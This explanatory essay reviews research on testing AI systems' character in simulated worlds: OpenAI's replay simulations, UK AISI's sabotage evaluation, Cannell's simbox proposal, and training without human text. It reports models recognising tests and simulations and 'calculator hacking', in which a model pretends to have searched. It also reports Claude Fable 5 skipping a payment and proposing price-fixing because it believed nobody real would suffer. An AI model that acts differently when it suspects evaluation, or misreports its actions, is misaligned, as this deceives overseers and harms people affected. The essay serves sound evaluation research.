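The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, some of which they have since fixed.

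Tools are harder to simulate. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one job, and each result depends on the state of machines outside the conversation. It may be impossible to reproduce all of those machines, but connecting an untested model to the real ones could cause the damage the researchers were trying to predict.

OpenAI's answer was to have another language model make up the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They showed a third model one real continuation of a session and one simulated continuation, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time once the tool simulator had four kinds of help:

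- the record of the original session
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a collection of past tool responses
- access to real network services that let it read but not change anything.

Since 50% would mean that the third model could not tell them apart, the simulation was then almost as convincing as real use, at least to that model.

### Ordinary work and unusual temptations

The UK's AI Security Institute, working outside the companies, got a similar result in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers summarised coding jobs that institute staff had given Claude, then had a language model simulate the users and tools while other models redid the jobs. Three Claude models compared these simulated sessions with the real ones. Most did worse than guessing, and the best identified the simulation 62% of the time.

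The institute mainly wanted to know whether a model would sabotage safety research at an AI company. When it tested this in the same simulation, the models could tell much better that they were looking at a test. In their reasoning, they often noted that the situations were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the environment, such as a tool that gives fake-looking responses, from clues in the task. Better simulation can remove clues in the environment, but a task that nobody gives to models in real use will look like a test however well someone simulates it. The institute found no sabotage, but it acknowledges that the models' awareness complicates this result.

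OpenAI's replay mostly avoids suspicious tasks because it samples what people ordinarily ask, but it can miss rare events. If something catastrophic happened once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million would have about a 10% chance of including it. Cannell most wants to test whether an agent that has won control of its world would keep it or give it up, and no sample of ChatGPT conversations contains that choice.

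### Realism borrowed from our world

OpenAI's simulation is convincing because almost all of its material comes from the real world. Real people wrote the messages, real programmers wrote the code, and the tool simulator could look things up on a real network. The replay meets one condition for a closed simulated world, since the model's replies never reach the user. But it isn't closed, because the conversations that make it realistic also contain information about the outside world, and the model had already learned a great deal about that world in training.

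A web-trained model judges whether something is realistic by comparing it with what it knows, and nearly all of that is about our world. If the developers removed everything in the simulation that came from our world, the model would no longer find it convincing. An agent trained from scratch in a simulated village has nothing to compare the village with, so its simulation could be both closed and convincing.

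*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) shows how far a simulated game can drift from the original. The researchers had a language model simulate ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, from instructions alone. An agent completed 97% of its tasks in the simulation, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the original game, only 3% worked. The simulation had consistently followed rules that the model made up. With a simulator based on records of the original game, 85% of the agent's runs worked in the original.

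The failed imitation would be a serious problem for OpenAI, which wants to predict behaviour in a particular real setting. It would matter less to Cannell, because he has no original village to match and roughly wants a world that follows its own rules. But he would still need reason to think that an agent's character in the village carries over to other settings.

Developers of other long-running simulations have also chosen to let in outside information rather than keep the simulation closed. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a platform that can run a society of language-model agents for as long as the researchers like. The platform gives the agents live data from the real world so that their reasoning is "not confined to a closed sandbox".

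### From short transcripts to a long life

The transcript tests probably overstate what a villager would notice in one conversation. The judging model is asked whether a transcript is a test, but nobody in the village will raise the subject. Many of the transcripts also contain exam questions. Unlike the judges, though, the villager can experiment with its surroundings, and over a long life it has many chances to put the clues together.

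A chat with a stranger could be a test or real use, because models have plenty of both, but no language model has ever had real use as a medieval miller. A model that remembers what it is therefore has a clue that the miller's world is simulated. In the terms used by Souly and colleagues, this clue is in the task, so a more realistic setting cannot remove it.

Simulated businesses come closer to village life than transcripts do. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and haggling with suppliers. The test lasts about 2,000 turns, compared with 10 to 175 for other well-known agent tests, according to a slide reproduced by AI Engineer (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the context as many millions of tokens. This is still short compared with a human life, since every ten million tokens would amount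 to about 23 days of human experience at Cannell's rate of 300 tokens a minute.

Some models running a simulated business have remarked that it is not real. Manthorpe's *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026) reported that the model "figured out it was in a simulation". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) quoted Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Fable 5 kept running the business, and the post describes no attempt to get out of the simulation.

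Knowing about the simulation seems to have made Fable 5 less scrupulous. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run proposed it to a competitor. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs thinks the model often excused itself on the grounds that nobody real would suffer. It still refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to, so it had not lost all its scruples. This is only one model in a business game, but it shows a problem with testing character in a simulation, because experimenters who saw such an agent cheat its neighbours could not tell whether it was cruel or just thought the neighbours did not exist.

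An agent can also notice a simulation without suspecting a test. *Trilemma* (2026) separates the two when it classifies agents' reasoning. It counts an agent as "simulation-aware" if the agent treats its environment as simulated but never treats the situation, the people or the data as built for it. Most such agents had noticed that the clock moved forward each time they used a tool. Such an agent might still show its real character, because it does not think anyone is judging it. But its world is no longer closed, since it believes something outside is running the clock.

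The builders of a simulation can fix some of the flaws that reveal it. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of keeping a crew alive in a simulated habitat, and in early runs the agents worked out that the habitat was a simulation. The sensors counted time from zero, some names were obvious placeholders, and two readings could carry exactly the same time. After correcting these faults, the researchers analysed 672 runs and found the words "simulation", "simulator" or "simulated" in only three of the agents' reports. The agents did not claim to be in a simulation in any of the three.

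The researchers say that this changed what the agents wrote, but that they cannot guarantee the agents believed the habitat was real. Their caution is justified, because models in the August study rarely mentioned a test that their internal activity had registered. To learn more, the researchers would have to examine the agents' internal activity as well as their reports.

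## What can an AI raised without our text do, and what does testing it show?

An agent that starts with random weights and learns only from the village meets the condition for a closed simulated world, which web-trained models do not. But such an agent may never become capable enough for its behavior to matter. Even if it does, its behavior may reveal little about the systems people train on human knowledge and use.

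### A good design with a poor education

Cannell accepts that his villagers would know very little, and counts this as a safety feature. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he writes that an agent's capability is in practice "completely constrained by its training data". According to a footnote, a grown agent's abilities depend on its design, the amount of computing used in its learning, and the quality and quantity of its training data. A villager might have an excellent design, but it has only its own experience of a place without science, while we have what Cannell describes as the compressed knowledge of 100 billion human lifetimes.

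Developers could therefore test a design that would be dangerous with internet access, using an agent no more dangerous than a clever farmer. But they would never see the dangerous version. They could watch how quickly the villager learned and how well it worked out the local magic, and would have to guess from that what the same design could do with a modern education. The guess might be good, but someone would first have to build an artificial villager with a farmer's abilities.

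### Games without human teachers

Games provide the best evidence that an AI can become very capable without human examples. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) recounts how DeepMind's AlphaZero reached an extremely high standard purely by playing against itself. But the rules of chess completely describe the world of chess. Each game also ends with a clear result, unlike life in a village, and a computer can play millions of games quickly.

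DeepMind later tried to produce agents with broader abilities. Its 2021 XLand paper, cited in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), described agents that learned many games in simulated 3D playgrounds and could then play some new ones. In 2023 its AdA agents learned new tasks in a similar world about as quickly as people did. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) classes AdA as open-ended reinforcement learning, in which developers know the range of possible tasks but not which ones the agent will face. These results were impressive at the time, but the tasks mostly involved moving simple objects around, and none required an agent to hold a conversation or keep a promise.

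Progress since then has been slower than progress in language models. *Vintix II* (2026) states that reinforcement learning lags behind in producing agents that can handle many kinds of tasks. It describes a 2025 system that did well on the tasks it had trained on but had limited success with unfamiliar ones. Vintix II tries to fix this with an agent that adapts to new tasks as it goes along without changing its weights, an ability a villager would need every day.

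Some recent projects use a language model as a teacher. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), a language model designs practice tasks for an agent that is learning Craftax, a survival game. The model is prompted to write short tasks that each exercise one weakness, and to choose starting equipment that a player would plausibly have by that point. An agent taught this way may never read any text, but a model trained on the web decides what it practises. Those decisions could carry traces of our world into a closed simulation, though probably far fainter ones than a whole corpus of machine-written text would.

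### Learning from brackets and grids

A model might acquire some of the skills behind reasoning before it sees any human text. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models on sequences generated by simple programs, such as correctly nested brackets or numbers to sort. These sequences contain no facts about people or computers, except what a model could infer from someone having chosen them.

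In one experiment, a model was given 30 pairs of symbols, then one symbol from a pair, and had to supply its partner. Training on brackets first raised its accuracy from 10% to 98%, presumably because matching brackets also requires finding the right earlier symbol. When the researchers shuffled the symbols within their generated sequences, the benefits disappeared.

The practice also made later training on ordinary data more efficient. After training on about two million generated tokens, a model needed 55% of the usual web text to reach the same loss. For computer code the figure was 67%, and for mathematics it was 86%, after about ten million generated tokens. Jiang and colleagues found improvements in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

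Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a language model on moving patterns on a grid of 12 × 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small neural network determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The researchers cut the grid into blocks of four cells, which gives 10⁴ = 10,000 possible blocks, and had the model predict the next block as if it were a word. Each sequence uses a new neural network with random weights, so the model has to work out a new rule every time instead of memorising one.

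Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million of these tokens and then on ordinary text. They measured the benefit with perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The largest model tested, with 3 billion weights, learned up to 1.6 times as fast as one trained on text alone, and its final perplexity was about 6% lower, which is a drop in average loss of −ln 0.94, or about 0.06. In a smaller model, starting with the grids worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Reasoning improved modestly, with the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rising from 36.6% to 37.9% on a set of school mathematics problems.

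Both studies still trained their models mostly on ordinary data. The 3-billion-weight model was trained on 98 billion tokens of text, and the grids made up less than 0.2% of its training. A model trained only on grids would be good at spotting patterns but would not have the language to ask a neighbour for an egg. Lee and colleagues hope that developers will eventually do all pretraining on generated data and then add a small, carefully chosen set of texts to teach meaning. They leave open whether grids can replace text on that scale, and in some of their experiments extra grid data stopped helping beyond a certain amount.

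If that hope comes true, the builders of a closed simulation could start with a model trained on grids and let it learn language from the villagers. It would have a head start over a model with random weights, but no knowledge of us.

### What reading is worth in an almost empty world

Knowledge from text helps even in an environment with very little to know about. *Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with agents that learned from scratch on a small square grid. Each agent started in the bottom-left corner, could move in four directions and earned a reward for reaching a particular square.

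In the easy version, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the agents received its coordinates. The GPT and Gemini models went straight there. The agents that learned from scratch needed several hundred moves of practice, because they first had to learn that the coordinates were related to the reward.

In the harder version, the goal was in a random, unknown place each time, so the agents had to search for it. None of the language models reliably covered the whole grid in the time allowed. Agents trained by trial and error, with up to a million moves of practice, did better. This result is probably out of date, because the best language models in the study were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, and current ones should have little trouble searching a small grid.

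The easy version is more relevant to the village. An agent with random weights does not know that a signpost points to a place, that a door opens or that a shout may be a warning. It would have to learn thousands of such things from experience before anyone could learn much from how it treated its neighbours.

Sasso and colleagues also let agents practise in a copy of the grid that GPT-4 simulated. In the easy version, this practice was enough to learn the best route, and in the harder one it greatly reduced the practice needed on the actual grid. An agent that has never read text can therefore benefit from it, but only because a model trained on web text simulates the grid where the agent practises.

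### Trained in simulation, on top of ordinary pretraining

Some systems that work well in the real world are described as if they had learned only in simulation. In March 2026 Ai2, an AI research institute, announced robot models "trained entirely in simulation" that could control real robots without further training. According to *MolmoB0T* (2026), they learned from 1.7 million simulated demonstrations of tasks such as picking things up and opening doors. In tests with real objects on tables, the main model succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a rival trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data.

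However, the main model builds on Molmo2-4B, which had already learned from a large collection of images and text, and the two other versions also include pretrained parts. "Entirely in simulation" is accurate only for the robot training. The researchers froze the part of the main model that processes images, partly so that it would not adapt to quirks of the simulated pictures. The weights of that part therefore did not change during training on the simulated demonstrations, and it kept everything it had learned about how our world looks.

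Carnegie Mellon University's Sim2Reason is a similar case. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations*, writes that it trains AI in simulated physics "instead of using static text data". *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that assembles random scenes from things like blocks and pulleys, simulates their motion and turns the results into written questions. A model earns a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulator's.

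The models that answered these questions were versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which had been through ordinary pretraining and had also learned to follow instructions. Most of them then trained on about 6,400 simulated questions, and Qwen3 on about half as many. The researchers tested them on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad:

| Model | Score before simulated training | Score after |
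|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 35.6% | 40.0% |

The simulator clearly helped, but the strongest model already had most of its final score before it was trained on any simulated questions. A model with random weights could not have interpreted those questions.

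Neither project was trying to build a closed world, so the earlier pretraining is not a flaw in either. But it would ruin a closed simulation, because the model has already seen photographs of offices, and training it on a million more demonstrations would not change that.

### Would a kind villager's design produce a kind assistant?

The robots used the same weights in the simulation and in the real world. Cannell instead plans to leave the villagers in their simulation and use their design to train a new agent on our knowledge.

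Suppose 100 agents of one design grow up separately and all turn out to be kind. If the design produced an unkind agent 3% of the time, the chance of a perfect record would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The developers could be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of agents raised in such villages would be unkind. But this is not direct evidence about an agent of the same design that has read the internet, since none of the 100 agents had.

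The new agent would have the knowledge that the simulation kept from the villagers. It would know how people deceive one another and how companies test AI systems. It might also know about the final test in the simbox, because Cannell's essay is on the web. It would therefore have good reason to suspect that someone was judging it, which the villagers did not suspect when they were kind.

Cannell expects advanced AI systems to have broadly similar goals and designs, so he considers the training environment the most important influence on what they become. If he is right, an AI trained on the internet should have a very different mind from one raised in a simulated village.

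Cannell's best answer is that kindness would come from a mechanism that works whatever the agent learns. The agent starts with a drive for "empowerment", the ability to influence its own future. As it grows up, it learns to predict others, which requires some internal representation of what they want. Simple built-in circuits find that representation and connect it to the agent's own goals, so that by adulthood it wants to help others get what they want. He compares these circuits to a baby's crude face detector, which responds to little more than a smiley face but still helps the brain locate the much better face recognition it later learns.

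Humans offer some support for this. Our brains have much the same design as those of people in 400 BCE, and knowing about computers does not seem to have made us less kind. But Cannell notes that such mechanisms depend on experience during a critical period and can fail if that experience is too unusual, as when a young bird imprints on the wrong animal. If an agent spent its early training on trillions of tokens of web text, its experience would be very unusual by the standards of the village, and its circuits might also attach to the wrong thing.

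Developers could test the design in many different worlds and look for trends, which Cannell hopes will lead to theories of how alignment changes as agents grow more capable. This would help, especially if agents stayed kind despite large changes in what they knew. Still, every closed test world has to leave out our knowledge, so developers would always be extrapolating when they predicted how an agent with that knowledge would behave.

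A commenter in an online discussion of simboxes pointed out another difference. The villagers' minds run separately from their world's physics, so nothing they do there can alter how they think. In our world, an agent can discover that its mind is a program on a particular machine and try to change it. A defender of simboxes replied that a capable agent would adjust to this discovery, and that the plan transfers only the design anyway. This reply addresses the worry that a released villager would be confused, but developers still would not know what an agent of that design would do once it could rewrite itself, because no villager had that ability.

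Cannell mentions that reusing some of a villager's training might take fewer resources than starting again. It would also keep the new agent closer to one that had passed the test. But once that agent read about simboxes, it could work out that its whole life had been an experiment.

### The cost of an informative village

Cannell estimates that simbox testing would add only one training run to the many experimental runs developers need anyway. With 50 runs, one more would add 2%. But the estimate assumes that all 50 take place in simboxes. A company that develops its models on web text would have to pay for a second research programme.

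The villagers also need time to grow up. In 2022, Cannell estimated that 1,000 high-end graphics chips could run 100 to 1,000 human-level agents at real-time speed or faster, if the agents shared most of their memory. At real-time speed, giving an agent thirty years of experience would take thirty years. To shorten this, he suggests running 100 copies of an agent, each in its own world, and combining what they learn. The copies might experience each other's memories as dreams. Each would learn almost 100 times as fast, so thirty years of learning would take about 110 days.

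Each copy takes a place that could have gone to a different agent. If the chips can run 1,000 agents, raising ten individuals takes 110 days, and testing 100 would take about three years. If they can run only 100 agents, the same test would take thirty years. Faster chips would shorten these times, but agents that share most of their skills and memories would still not be independent, so 100 kind ones would be much weaker evidence than the calculation above implies. Cannell recognises that too much sharing would produce a hive mind and leave many possible kinds of mind unexplored.

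A reviewer of Cannell's essay worried most that the simulated world would not get enough computing power to be realistic. The reviewer thought a small village might be enough to expose a psychopath, but finding out how an agent treats outsiders would take a larger society. A world with few resources might also produce agents with modest ambitions, which would seem safer than they would be in our world.

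Cannell replied that the agents' minds would account for most of the computation. The world's physics would not need to support computers, and video games already create vast worlds and fill them with simple characters using little computation. But simple characters may be poorly suited to testing kindness, since an agent might notice that they do not suffer. Some questions are also harder to test in a world without computers. The reviewer asked how an agent would handle uploading human minds, and Cannell conceded that this might be more difficult to model in such a world.

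### Who would pay for it?

Investors are already backing research into AI that learns without large amounts of human data, mainly because they hope it will be more capable. Exame reports that by April 2026 David Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, had raised $1.1 billion without an established product. Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers general knowledge for itself. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* says he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company has since hired several more researchers, including Wojciech Czarnecki, who co-wrote the XLand paper. If the company succeeds, developers would have a capable agent that could live in a closed simulation, though nobody had built it for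 that purpose.

But an agent that learns from experience does not have to be in a simulation. The reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. On this view, an agent would learn better from the real world than from any simulated village, and an agent that learned there would not be in a closed world.

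Most customers also want an AI that knows about the real world. Cannell's plan could give them one, because the final agent learns from human knowledge and the plan only adds testing. The 2026 proposal to train AI on an invented world would give up much more, because nearly every current use depends on real-world training. Its author thinks many of these uses could survive, with considerable effort, if a weaker AI supplied the necessary facts.

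The author does not expect competition to lead companies to adopt such a scheme, since cutting corners would be far cheaper. The proposal would appeal to them mainly because, unlike a demand to stop, it would let them keep building powerful systems. That might persuade a company that would otherwise have to stop, but a company free to train on the web has little reason to accept the extra cost.
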